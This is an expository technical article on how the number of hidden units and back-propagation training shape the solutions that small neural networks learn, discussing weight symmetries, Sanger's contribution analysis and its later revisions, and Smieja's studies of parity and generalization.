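# How the number of hidden units and back-propagation training shape what a neural network learns

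## Hidden units, back-propagation and what counts as a different solution

An artificial neural network is a function built from simple processing units that pass values to one another along connections. Each connection multiplies the value it carries by an adjustable number, its weight. In a feed-forward network, values travel only from input units, which hold the data, towards output units, which hold the network's answer. Most such networks also have hidden units in between. The designer chooses the number of hidden units, but training determines what each one responds to. Two networks can therefore learn the same task equally well but compute their answers differently.

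Some tasks are impossible for a network without hidden units. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explain in their 1986 chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network connecting inputs directly to outputs gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Exclusive-or requires different outputs for similar inputs, and the same output for 00 and 11, which have nothing in common. A hidden layer recodes the inputs so that 00 and 11 can be close together.

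With one hidden layer, the response of hidden unit j to the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on is

hⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ)

and output unit k then computes

oₖ = σ(Σⱼ aₖⱼhⱼ + sₖ).

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, aₖⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to output k, and bⱼ and sₖ are constants called biases. The function σ is nonlinear. Older work mostly used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which runs from 0 to 1, or the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which runs from −1 to 1. Without a nonlinear function in the hidden layer, the layer would not let the network compute anything new, because two linear steps in a row amount to one linear step. Many networks leave out the outer σ, so the output is a weighted sum. The number of hidden units in a layer is its width, written H below.

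### One step of back-propagation

Training starts from an error measure. For one input with targets tₖ, Rumelhart and his co-authors used

E = ½ Σₖ (tₖ − oₖ)².

Gradient descent works out how E would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers E. Back-propagation is the efficient way of working this out. It first computes an error signal for each output unit, then passes those signals backwards through the weights to get one for each hidden unit. For logistic units the two signals are

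δₖ = (tₖ − oₖ)oₖ(1 − oₖ) and δⱼ = hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) Σₖ δₖaₖⱼ.

Each weight then changes by η (the learning rate) times the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the value it carries.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with all biases fixed at zero. The weights from the first input to the hidden units are 0.5 and −0.3, and the weights from the hidden units to the output are 0.8 and −0.6. When the input is (1, 0), the hidden activations are σ(0.5) = 0.622 and σ(−0.3) = 0.426. The output is σ(0.8 × 0.622 − 0.6 × 0.426) = σ(0.243) = 0.560, which is below the target of 1, and E is 0.0966.

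The output's error signal is (1 − 0.560) × 0.560 × 0.440 = 0.108. With η = 0.5, the weight from the first hidden unit to the output increases by 0.5 × 0.108 × 0.622 = 0.034, to 0.834. By the same rule, the other outgoing weight changes from −0.6 to −0.577. The first hidden unit's error signal is 0.622 × 0.378 × 0.108 × 0.8 = 0.020, so its incoming weight rises from 0.5 to 0.510. The second hidden unit's error signal is −0.016, so its incoming weight falls from −0.3 to −0.308. The weights from the second input do not change because that input is 0. After this step, the output is 0.569 and E is 0.0930. Training repeats the step over all the examples, often hundreds or thousands of times.

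The two hidden units moved in opposite directions here only because their outgoing weights had opposite signs, which were arbitrary at the start. The step strengthened the response of the first unit, which pushed the output up, and weakened the response of the second, which pushed it down. The starting weights therefore help determine what each unit does. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that if all weights start equal, the hidden units receive identical error signals and remain copies of one another, so training begins from small random weights. The seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, determines these weights.

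### The critical number and spare hidden units

A task's critical number is the smallest number of hidden units a network needs to solve it. This number depends on how the units are connected as well as on the task. Exclusive-or needs two hidden units in an ordinary layered network, but only one if the inputs also connect directly to the output.

For most tasks nobody can derive the critical number, so experimenters estimate it by training networks of growing width until one succeeds. Smieja (1989), in *Learning and Generalization in Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, did this for networks with three to eight binary inputs and a single output. For comparison, he assumed that a network storing unrelated facts needs about one adjustable weight per fact. Counting only the weights and biases that feed the hidden layer, nine per hidden unit when there are eight inputs,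 a task with all 256 input patterns would need roughly 256/9, or 28, hidden units. Tasks with random targets roughly matched this estimate. When Smieja instead generated the targets from one fixed set of interactions between pairs of inputs, the number of hidden units required grew much more slowly. The critical number therefore depends on how much regularity a task contains, not just on the number of examples. His figures are strictly upper limits, because a training run can fail on a network that would have been large enough with better weights.

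Spare hidden units, those beyond the critical number, usually make training faster. In one series of exclusive-or runs, Rumelhart and his colleagues found that the average number of presentations fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. It is less clear what the spare units end up doing. Smieja trained a network with 15 hidden units on a task that needed only five, and found that some units had negligible weights on all their incoming and outgoing connections. Rumelhart's group also saw unused units and found them useful, because studying solutions that left some hidden units unused often led them to a smaller network.

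On a different task, an artificial diagnosis problem, Smieja concluded that the network spread its information over all the weights. His evidence was that the weights typically got smaller as he widened the hidden layer from 10 to 70 units. For instance, the standard deviation of the incoming weights fell from 2.24 to 1.06. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the standard deviation would also fall if a few units had large weights and many had weights near zero.

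The error measure E depends on the hidden units only through the network's outputs, so it is the same for any two arrangements of hidden units that produce the same outputs. A hidden unit has no target of its own, only an error signal that back-propagation derives from the outputs. Suppose two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias. Outgoing weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 3 and −1 then give the same output for every possible input, and therefore the same E. The weights a trained network ends up with depend on where they started and the path they took during training.

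### Different weights, same function

Even without spare units, comparing two networks weight by weight is misleading, because hidden units have no natural order. Swapping units 1 and 2, together with all their connections, changes the weight tables but not the sums the units feed into. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) notes that this holds for any activation function σ.

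Units with a symmetric response allow a second change. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the contribution 3 tanh(x₁ − 2x₂) equals −3 tanh(−x₁ + 2x₂). Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights therefore leaves the output unchanged. For logistic units, σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so keeping the output unchanged also requires adding a constant to the biases of the output units.

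A layer of H units has H! possible orders, and each unit can have either sign, so every tanh network belongs to a family of

H! × 2ᴴ

equivalent versions, a count that *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011) gives for each hidden layer. Two hidden units have 8 versions, three have 48, and ten have 3,715,891,200. Two training runs could arrive at the same solution and have almost no chance of showing it in their weight tables.

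If two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden units and differ only by reordering and sign flips. A network has no redundant units if every hidden unit has some non-zero incoming weight and some non-zero outgoing weight, and no two units share the same incoming weights and bias up to a change of sign. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) set out this result in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, and it goes back to work by Sussmann in 1992. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* proves a similar theorem for feed-forward tanh networks whose weights avoid certain special coincidences.

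Two of the theorem's conditions matter in practice. The first is that the networks have no redundant units. A network with redundant units has infinitely many equivalent versions, as the example with the shared outgoing weight of 2 showed. (A unit that the task doesn't require is not necessarily redundant in this sense, because it can still alter the function.) The second is that the two networks agree over a whole region of inputs, whereas training only fits them to the examples. Two networks can both get exclusive-or right on its four input patterns and behave differently at the points in between. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares two networks trained to recognise the inside of an ellipse, each about 99% accurate, whose hidden units have boundary lines in quite different places. We can't tell from equal accuracy whether these are two versions of one function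 or two slightly different functions.

### Four levels of comparison

It helps to specify the level at which two networks are being compared. Weights are the most literal level but the least informative, because relabelling hidden units or flipping signs can change the weights without changing the network's output. The second level is the role of single units, where the comparison is whether a hidden unit in one network responds to the same inputs as a unit in the other. Relabelling doesn't affect this comparison, because each unit can be matched with the most similar unit in the other network.

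The third level describes the hidden layer as a whole. With H hidden units, the layer's response to one input is a point in H-dimensional space, and the representational geometry is the pattern of distances between the points for different inputs. Relabelling units, flipping their signs and rotating the whole set of points all preserve these distances, though rotation can change the role of every unit. For example, two hidden units might respond to item A with (0.8, 0) and to item B with (0, 0.8), while in another network the responses are (0.57, 0.57) and (−0.57, 0.57). The distance between A and B is about 1.13 in both networks, but only the first has a separate unit for each item.

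In a local code, each hidden unit stands for one item or category, so eight items need eight units. In a distributed code, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. Three units that are either on or off can represent eight items this way, because they have eight possible patterns. Someone inspecting units one at a time can easily read a local code but may make little sense of a distributed one.

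Principal components analysis is a common way round this difficulty. It takes the cloud of hidden-layer responses and finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each direction is a weighted mixture of hidden units, and if a few directions account for most of the spread, they can describe the layer more compactly than its units do. (Sanger's 1989 study applied the method to contributions, a measure of how far each hidden unit pushes an output towards its target.)

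The fourth level is the algorithm, the step-by-step description of what the network computes. Rumelhart and his co-authors trained a network with two hidden units to report whether a string of six bits is symmetric about its middle. Each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign for mirrored positions, so the weighted sum of a symmetric string was zero. The weights on each side had sizes in the ratio 1:2:4, which prevented asymmetric strings from also summing to zero. The second hidden unit had the same weights as the first with all signs reversed, so any asymmetry switched on one of the two units and turned the output off. In effect, the network takes the weighted sum of one half, subtracts that of the mirrored other half, and tests for zero. A network with six hidden units could instead use two units to check each mirrored pair for a mismatch. Both methods give the right answer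 for every string, but only the first fits into two hidden units. The extra units make the second algorithm possible, but training may not find it.

Networks can agree at one of these levels and differ at another, and not only in contrived cases. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) showed that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extended this to nonlinear networks in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They trained networks with two hidden units on exclusive-or from random starts and obtained six distinct solutions in two families. The families compute different functions that agree on the task, and their geometries, measured by the overlap between hidden responses,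 are almost uncorrelated. The researchers then built networks with exactly the same function and nearly uncorrelated geometries by adding hidden units that cancel out or duplicate existing ones.

Rectified linear units pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. For networks of these units, Theiss and colleagues proved that adding hidden units widens the range of geometries compatible with a given function, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. If the test inputs are sufficiently independent of one another, a network can be made to match or oppose any chosen geometry almost perfectly without changing its outputs. For ten test inputs, 44 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough.

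This theorem is about which networks exist, and back-propagation may never produce the strange ones. Theiss and colleagues also found that choosing the network with the smallest sum of squared weights, among all those that compute a given function, often removes the freedom and leaves only one geometry. That geometry is the same at every width, including for all six exclusive-or solutions. In the linear case, Braun and colleagues found that networks must use task-specific representations to tolerate noise in their weights, but not to tolerate noise in their inputs. The error measure E has no term for small weights or robustness, so experiments are needed to show whether ordinary training has an equivalent effect. Which of the four levels, if any, can anyone predict before training from the architecture alone, meaning the number of units and how they connect?

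## Sanger's 1989 analysis of what each hidden unit contributes

Dennis Sanger's 1989 paper *Contribution Analysis*, published in the journal *Connection Science*, described a way to work out what each hidden unit in a trained network is responsible for. He was more interested in how a unit affects the outputs than in which inputs activate it.

His test case was a small version of NETtalk, the network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987 to turn written English into phonemes, the separate sounds that make up speech. NETtalk learned to pronounce words from examples, whereas text-to-speech products of the period looked up common and irregular words in a stored table and used pronunciation rules for the rest. Text moves one letter at a time through a window of input units, and the output units give the sound of the letter in the middle. The neighbouring letters matter because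 English spelling is irregular. The i sounds different in "pint" and "tint", and the e in "cake" is silent.

Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, describes a later version of the same design. Its window is 13 letters wide, with 26 input units for each position, and it has 300 hidden units. It has two sets of 38 output units because a single letter, such as the x in "box", can stand for two sounds. In such a network, nobody can tell from the task which hidden units will handle which sounds, or whether they will divide the work by sound at all.

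### Weight times activation

The obvious places to look for a unit's role are its outgoing weights and its activations. Sanger thought that either could mislead if taken alone. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, summarise his reasoning: a large weight has little effect if the unit behind it is barely active, and a very active unit has little effect if its outgoing weight is small. He therefore multiplied the two, and added a sign to show whether the result helps or hinders. In the notation used earlier, the contribution of hidden unit j to output unit k on input pattern p is

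cⱼₖₚ = aₖⱼ × hⱼₚ × (2tₖₚ − 1).

The last factor is 1 when the target is 1 and −1 when the target is 0, so a positive contribution pushes the output towards its target and a negative one pushes it away.

Suppose the target is 1. One hidden unit has an outgoing weight of 4 and an activation of 0.05, and another has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 0.9. Their contributions are 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the unit with the smaller weight contributes more than twice as much. If the activations on another input are 0.5 and 0.9, the second unit is still more active, but the first contributes 2.0 and the second only 0.45. Ranking the units by weight alone or by activation alone would therefore give the wrong order for one of the two inputs.

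Activations were misleading in Bullinaria's reading network. When he grouped words by the distances between their hidden-layer responses, "give" ended up with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", even though the network pronounced all four words correctly. The distances didn't reflect the differences in pronunciation because they count every hidden unit equally, whereas the outgoing weights make some units affect the output far more than others.

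For one output and one input, the hidden units' contributions plus the output's bias add up to the total input to the output unit, provided the bias is multiplied by the same sign used for the contributions. This total is counted as positive if it points towards the target, so a logistic output is on the correct side of 0.5 exactly when the total is positive.

A unit can contribute negatively even when it is working properly. Logistic units never have negative activations, so a unit with a positive outgoing weight contributes negatively on every input whose target is 0. If the unit works well, either its activation on those inputs is close to zero, which keeps the negative contribution small, or other units and the bias outweigh it.

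### Slicing the array

Each contribution is specific to one hidden unit, one output unit and one input pattern, so a network's contributions form a three-dimensional array. For example, a network with four hidden units, three output units and 100 input patterns has 1,200 contributions. To make the array manageable, Sanger cut it into two-dimensional slices and applied principal components analysis to each.

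A slice for one output unit holds the contributions of all the hidden units to that output, which form a 4 by 100 table in the toy network. If two hidden units tend to contribute to this output on the same inputs, their contributions rise and fall together, and the analysis combines them into one component. Each component describes a group of hidden units that share a function, which is why Sanger associated these slices with distributed responsibilities.

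A slice for one hidden unit holds its contributions to all the outputs, here a 3-by-100 table. Its components show which outputs the unit affects together, and on which inputs. In a reading network, they could show that a unit matters mainly to a few vowels. Sanger called this kind of responsibility local. The term describes what the slice shows about one unit, which may still be part of a distributed code.

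According to Shultz and Elman, Sanger used both kinds of slice on the small NETtalk to extract local and distributed responsibilities. Bullinaria also credits him with showing the advantages of contributions on a simplified reading model. A practical drawback is that the approach requires a separate analysis for each output unit and each hidden unit. A network of the size Bullinaria used would need 76 + 300 = 376 sets of components, none of which would describe the network as a whole.

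### Contributions in small and large networks

As a hidden layer grows, the average contribution of each unit should shrink in inverse proportion to the number of units, as long as the total input required by the output unit stays the same. For example, a logistic output unit needs a total input of about 2.2 to reach 0.9. If its bias is zero, five hidden units must contribute an average of 0.44 each, while fifty must contribute an average of 0.044.

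The same average can come from very different distributions of contributions, though. All fifty units might contribute a little, or five might contribute almost everything and the other 45 almost nothing. Some units might also make large contributions that others cancel. In the earlier example of two hidden units with identical incoming weights, the three interchangeable pairs of outgoing weights give contributions of 2h and 0, h and h, or 3h and −h when the target is 1. All three networks compute the same function, but an analyst would conclude that the second unit contributes nothing in one network, as much as the first unit in another, and against the correct output in the third. When a network has redundant units, neither the task nor the function it computes determines how much each unit contributes.

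Bullinaria used contributions to study how much networks of different sizes depend on single units and connections. He changed the definition slightly, taking the sign from the network's total input to the output unit instead of from the target. The two versions agree when the output is on the correct side of 0.5. When the network makes a mistake, Sanger's version measures the push towards the correct answer, and Bullinaria's measures the push towards the answer the network gives.

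Sanger then divided each contribution by the total of all contributions, including the output's threshold. If the ratio is above 1, removing that contribution reverses the sign of the total and flips the output. For example, contributions of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5 add up to 0.8. The first has a ratio of 1.125, and without it the total is −0.1. If ten units contributed 0.08 each, the total would again be 0.8, but every ratio would be 0.1.

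In a simple model that Bullinaria studied with Nick Chater in 1995, every input pattern depended on at least one contribution with a ratio above 1 when the network had the minimum number of hidden units. The share of such patterns fell as the network grew, and reached zero above roughly 150 hidden units. This result follows partly from the definition of the minimum, since removing any unit from such a network must cause an error on some input. But the definition doesn't require every input to have an indispensable contribution, so that part of the result is informative. Bullinaria found it worrying that a reasonably robust network needed tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units.

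These ratios measure dependence on individual units but show little about what the units have in common. If no single contribution matters much, the network could contain many near-copies of a few units, or many units with different roles. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the contributions across inputs, and the components in Sanger's slices provide that comparison.

Spare hidden units also make it easier to find structure that the network doesn't use. Bullinaria's reading task needs about 30 hidden units, and he compared a network of that size with his main network, which had 300. The three largest principal components of the hidden activations accounted for about 38% of the variation with 30 units, but only 24% with 300. He also looked for the direction in hidden-unit space that best separates words with a long i from words with a short i, and adjusted it until it classified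 his examples correctly. When he instead assigned the words to two groups at random, the same procedure could still find a direction that separated them with 300 units, but not with 30.

The network's outgoing weights define the direction that determines its choice between the two sounds. Bullinaria's adjusted direction was 3° away from it in the small network and 63° away in the large one. A method that looks for a distinction in the activations can therefore find it in a large network even when the outputs depend on something else. Contributions reduce this risk somewhat because they include the outgoing weights.

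### Networks that add hidden units as they learn

Sanger's method applies to networks with one hidden layer. In 1993 Shultz and Elman extended it to cascade-correlation, a training procedure that Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere had introduced in 1990. Cascade-correlation adds hidden units during training, so the designer doesn't choose their number in advance. Training starts with the inputs connected directly to the outputs. Whenever the error must fall further, the procedure adds the candidate unit whose activations correlate best with the remaining error. Each new unit gets its own layer and receives values from all the inputs and all earlier hidden units.

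Every input and hidden unit also connects directly to the outputs. Hidden activations alone can't explain such a network, because much of the inputs' effect on the outputs bypasses the hidden units. Shultz and Elman calculated a contribution for every connection from an input or hidden unit to an output. They put all the contributions into one table, with a row for each output connection and a column for each input pattern, and ran a single principal components analysis on it rather than slicing a three-dimensional array. Their targets were −0.5 and 0.5, so they multiplied by 2t where Sanger had used 2t − 1.

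Sanger trained three networks on each task. One task was a continuous form of exclusive-or, with 100 points spread over a square. The target was positive in the upper-left and lower-right quarters and negative in the other two. The three networks reached different solutions, with somewhat different numbers of hidden units and components that combined different connections. In all three, however, two components were enough to sort the points into four clusters of 25, one for each quarter. The hidden units produced this separation jointly, and none was dedicated to recognising a single quarter.

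In the arithmetic tasks, a network received two numbers from 0 to 9 and a comparison number, and had to indicate whether the sum or product of the first two was greater than, less than or equal to the comparison number. Three networks learned addition, three learned multiplication, and three learned both. All the addition networks had two components. One ran from "greater" to "less" with "equal" in the middle, and the other separated "equal" from the rest. The hidden units in these networks mainly detected equality, since addition needs no hidden unit when every unit already sums its inputs. Multiplication is nonlinear, so the hidden units also helped with the main distinction between "greater" and "less". The multiplication networks had three or four components. The networks that learned both operations had three components each, which also distinguished addition problems from multiplication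 problems.

The hardest task was to tell apart two interlocking spirals, each winding three times around the centre, from 194 points. In every network, the points with extreme scores on the main components formed an hourglass shape, but its orientation differed between networks. Shultz and Elman concluded that the networks varied in detail but learned all the important distinctions available in the training examples.

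### The trouble with using the target

The spirals exposed a problem with Sanger's definition. Every point (x, y) on one spiral has a mirror point (−x, −y) on the other, and Shultz and Elman found that the two points always had matching scores. The analysis clearly showed the task's symmetry but not how the network told the spirals apart.

The target sign explains at least part of this. Suppose an input of 2 reaches the output through a direct connection with weight w, and the target is positive. The scaled contribution is 2w. At the mirror point, the input is −2 and the target is negative, so the contribution before scaling is −2w, and multiplying it by −1 for the target gives 2w again.

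Shultz and Elman also objected more generally that targets don't belong in a description of how a trained network computes its answer. Training uses the targets to correct errors, but the trained network works without them. If the targets are left out, though, the analyst can no longer tell from a contribution's sign whether it helped or hindered.

Scaling can also create agreement between networks. In the addition task, the target signs for the two outputs are (+, −) for "greater", (−, +) for "less" and (+, +) for "equal". A bias unit always has an activation of 1, so its two scaled contributions are these signs multiplied by fixed weights. Principal components analysis of those two rows alone would give one component running from "greater" to "less", with "equal" in the middle, and another separating "equal" from the rest. Shultz and Elman reported this pattern for all three addition networks.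 They mention bias contributions in the multiplication networks, and if the addition tables also included them, the data contained this pattern regardless of what the networks had learned.

Logistic hidden units provide a further reason to leave out the target. Flipping such a unit's signs, with the matching correction to the output's bias, changes its unscaled contribution from ah to −a(1 − h), which equals ah − a. This constant shift does not affect how contributions vary together. With Sanger's scaling, however, the shift is −a for inputs with a target of 1 and +a for inputs with a target of 0, so the components can change even though the two networks are the same solution with a sign flipped.

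Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, dropped the target from the definition of a contribution, leaving the product of weight and activation. This gave clearer components on continuous exclusive-or. Two followed the x and y inputs, and a third separated positive from negative targets.

### Covariances instead of correlations

The result also depends on whether the analyst standardises each row of contributions to have the same spread before looking for components. Standardising amounts to analysing correlations, while keeping the original spreads means analysing covariances. The earlier papers had used correlations, but Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane argued for covariances in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*.

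Suppose two hidden units have identical activations h but outgoing weights of 4 and 0.1, so their contributions are 4h and 0.1h. Standardising divides each contribution by its standard deviation, which is proportional to the weight, so the two rows become identical. In general, the correlation between two units' unscaled contributions is the correlation between their activations, with at most a change of sign. Analysing correlations therefore discards the size of the weights, which was half of Sanger's reason for using contributions. Covariances keep the difference in size, and in this example the first unit's contribution has 1,600 times the variance of the second's.

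Shultz and colleagues tested the change on the same kinds of task, again with three networks per task. The variance shares below are for the first network for each task.

| Task | Hidden units added | Components and variance covered | Main distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous exclusive-or | 5 or 6 | 3 components, 96.0% | Positive or negative target; x input; y input |
| Addition and multiplication | 7 or 8 | 4 components, 88.9% | Greater or less; addition or multiplication; each of the two numbers |
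| Two spirals | 12 to 16 | 6 components, 97.9% | Which spiral; x input; y input; particular regions |

The gain was greatest on the spirals, where neither of the earlier analyses had separated the two classes. Two components now separated all but 11 points on each spiral. These were the second and fourth largest, with 20.7% and 9.8% of the variance. The largest component, with 40.7%, followed the x input, so a component's size is a poor guide to its importance for the answer.

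Shultz and colleagues reported similar results for the other two networks on each task, even though the networks differed in the number of hidden units and in the signs and sizes of their weights. These contributions contain no target values, so scaling by targets can't explain the agreement.

### How much three networks can show

Some of this agreement was inevitable. The unscaled contributions to an output, plus any bias, add up to the total that determines the answer, so in a network that answers correctly, these totals must differ between the classes it has to distinguish. Finding that every successful network separates "greater" from "less" therefore confirms that the networks learned the task but shows little about how they learned it.

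The direct connections also make other distinctions likely. The x input's contribution through its direct connection is the weight multiplied by x, so the table contains a row proportional to x, whatever the hidden units do. In the arithmetic networks, one input was 0 for addition and 1 for multiplication, and Shultz and colleagues found that its contributions were strongly associated with the component separating the two operations. Training still determines the size of these weights, and a row with a tiny weight would barely affect a covariance analysis. But an analyst could have predicted from the architecture that such components were possible. Running the same analysis on untrained networks with the same connections would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture.

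The networks had the most freedom in their hidden units, and the evidence of agreement is thinner there. In the first exclusive-or network, hidden units 2, 3 and 4 were mainly responsible for separating positive from negative targets. This doesn't show which units, or how many, do this in another network. The components also don't describe an algorithm. Two networks could both separate the four quarters of the square but use different combinations of hidden units to place the boundaries between them.

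Networks trained on the same task also differed little in size, by one unit in two of the tasks and by at most four in the third. These differences came from random variation between runs, not from a controlled change in width. Cascade-correlation also tends to produce small networks, because it adds units only as the error requires. A back-propagation network with ten times the units it needs might behave quite differently, since its units all learn at once from a shared error, whereas cascade-correlation chooses each new unit to deal with the error left by the previous ones.

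Three runs could also easily miss other kinds of solution. If a third of all runs led to a different kind, three runs would miss it 30% of the time, since (2/3)³ is about 0.30. If one run in ten did, three runs would miss it 73% of the time, and an experimenter would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Theiss and colleagues found that even exclusive-or with two hidden units has six distinct solutions, so three networks can show at most half of them.

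Shultz and Elman suggested a test that would strengthen an interpretation of any single network. If a hidden unit is closely associated with one component, removing the unit should damage the distinction that component represents. This is easiest to test in a small network, because in one with many spare units, the remaining units may contribute enough to keep the output correct.

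## Parity and exclusive-or: how the number of solutions grows with hidden units

Counting the solutions to a task requires a rule for deciding when two trained networks have the same solution. Smieja proposed such a rule in his 1989 thesis and applied it to parity, where the output should be 1 when an odd number of binary inputs are on. With two inputs, parity is exclusive-or. Under this rule, the weights don't matter; networks are compared by how their hidden layers respond to the training patterns, which is a comparison of representational geometry.

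### A score for comparing two solutions

Each training pattern produces a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. Smieja rescaled these points so that the one furthest from the origin was at distance 1, because halving every hidden response and doubling every outgoing weight would leave the outputs unchanged. He then measured the distance lᵢⱼ between the points for each pair of patterns i and j. The similarity of two networks, a and b, is

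C = 1 / (1 + Σ |lᵢⱼ(a) − lᵢⱼ(b)|),

where the sum includes every pair of patterns once. C is 1 if all the distances agree, and it falls towards 0 as the differences add up. Because it depends only on distances, two networks can score 1 even if their individual units have different roles.

Training stops when the outputs are close enough to their targets, so two runs that reach the same solution still end with slightly different distances. Smieja therefore left differences smaller than a tolerance of about 0.1 out of the sum. Without the tolerance, the score would depend heavily on the number of patterns. Four patterns form six pairs, so a difference of 0.05 in every pair would give C = 1/1.3 = 0.77. Thirty-two patterns form 496 pairs, and the same difference in each would give C = 1/25.8 = 0.04, although the two geometries match just as closely. He also made some allowance for wider hidden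 layers, where the distances tend to be larger.

### Three networks trained on two-bit parity

Smieja illustrated the score with three networks that had learned two-bit parity, each with two hidden units. It wasn't clear from the weights which of them had the same solution. Networks 2 and 3 scored 1.000 against each other, so they shared a solution. Network 1 had a different one, since it scored only 0.271 against network 2 and 0.274 against network 3.

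In one of the two solutions, the hidden layer responds almost identically to 00 and 11, and its responses to 01 and 10 are at opposite corners of the square of possible responses. In the other, 01 and 10 share a corner, and 00 and 11 are at opposite corners. In both arrangements, a straight line can separate the patterns with target 1 from those with target 0, so the output unit can classify them correctly.

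The two groupings also correspond to different algorithms. If 00 and 11 share a corner, one hidden unit distinguishes 01 from the other three patterns and the other does the same for 10. The output is on when either pattern is present. If 01 and 10 share a corner, one hidden unit indicates whether at least one input is on, and the other indicates whether both are. The output is on when the first condition holds and the second doesn't.

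An idealised version shows where the low scores come from. If hidden units range from −1 to 1 and every pattern sits exactly at a corner, then after rescaling, neighbouring corners are 1.41 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart.

| Pair of patterns | Distance when 00 and 11 share a corner | Distance when 01 and 10 share a corner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 01 and 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
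| Each of the other four pairs | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The differences add up to 4, so C is 1/5, or 0.2. Smieja's score of 0.271 corresponds to a total difference of about 2.7, presumably because his trained networks didn't place the patterns exactly at the corners. The score of 1.000 means every difference between networks 2 and 3 was within the tolerance. It doesn't show that the two networks respond alike to points between the four training patterns.

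### More hidden units, more solutions

Smieja then trained networks of different widths on parity with two, three, four and five inputs, and used C to calculate the percentage of solutions that were unique. The percentage rose as he added hidden units, and it rose much faster for tasks with more inputs. In the widest networks, every solution appeared to be unique. But the percentage reaches 100 whenever all the runs in an experiment end in different solutions, whether the task has a few hundred solutions or many millions.

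The harder versions of parity had more varied solutions. Smieja's explanation was that parity requires very different responses to patterns that are almost the same, so training tends to spread the patterns over the corners of the hidden-unit space. A layer of H units has 2ᴴ corners, and each extra input doubles the number of patterns, so adding hidden units or inputs increases the number of possible arrangements.

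Smieja also used the corners to explain why he found no solutions with fewer hidden units than inputs. Five-bit parity, for example, has 32 patterns, but four hidden units have only 16 corners. This doesn't establish a minimum, because patterns with the same target can share a corner, as they do in both of his exclusive-or solutions. A network can solve n-bit parity using only n + 1 corners if its first hidden unit switches on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on. Setiono and Hui (1993), in *Some n-bit parity problems are solvable by feedforward networks*, started with two hidden units and added another whenever training failed. They solved some parity problems with fewer hidden units than inputs, so Smieja's lower limit applies only to what his training runs achieved.

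### Why spare units blur the boundaries

Counting solutions makes sense only if they are separate. Smieja expected the scores for small networks to form two clusters, one near 1 for pairs with the same solution and one nearer 0 for pairs with different solutions. An experimenter can then choose a threshold between the clusters. The resulting groups should also be consistent, so that if network a matches b and b matches c, a matches c.

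Spare hidden units make this harder. A hidden unit may end up responding to just one pattern, and training can then change its weights without disturbing the representation of the other patterns. One solution can turn into another through a series of small steps while the network keeps giving the right answers. With four hidden units, each of the four exclusive-or patterns could have its own unit, although Smieja noted that this isn't necessarily the easiest solution for training to reach.

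Suppose three networks, a, b and c, lie along such a path. The distances in a and b differ by a total of 0.5, as do those in b and c, and those in a and c differ by 1. The scores are 0.67 for a and b, 0.67 for b and c, and 0.5 for a and c. With a threshold of 0.6, a matches b and b matches c, but a doesn't match c, so any count of solutions is arbitrary. The two clusters of scores merged in this way as Smieja added hidden units.

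The score also counts every hidden unit equally, whether or not it affects the output, as Bullinaria's distances between words do. For example, two networks could both use the idealised solution in which 01 and 10 share a corner, with a third hidden unit that has no outgoing weight. In the first network the extra unit always stays at 0, and in the second it is 1 for the pattern 00 and −1 for the other three. The two networks compute their outputs in exactly the same way, but C is only 0.51. Some of the variety that Smieja counted in his wider networks may have come from units that contributed little to the answer.

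### Generalization with up to 70 hidden units

The growing number of solutions worried Smieja because the training patterns might no longer determine how a network responds to new patterns. If each solution implied a different guess about a pattern left out of training, wider networks would generalize worse. He tested this on his artificial diagnosis task, which had five symptoms as inputs and the likelihoods of three diseases as outputs. He generated the correct likelihoods for each disease from a separate, fixed set of interactions between symptoms.

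The task has 32 possible combinations of symptoms. Smieja trained networks on 70% of them and tested them on the rest. His generalization score was

G = (eᵣ − e) / eᵣ,

where e is the network's average error on the untrained combinations and eᵣ, about 0.176, is the error he expected from random guessing. A perfect network scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing scores 0.

Smieja started with the smallest hidden layer that could learn the training patterns and went up to 70 units, and G stayed at about the same level. A related experiment, in which he varied the share of combinations used for training, gives an idea of that level. As that share increased, the logarithm of 1 − G fell roughly in a straight line, with an intercept of −0.36 and a slope of −4.47. If the logarithm is natural, the line gives an average G of about 0.82 when 30% of the combinations are used for training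 and 0.97 when 70% are. The choice of combinations also mattered, particularly when the training set was small, and Smieja concluded that it affected generalization more than the width of the hidden layer did.

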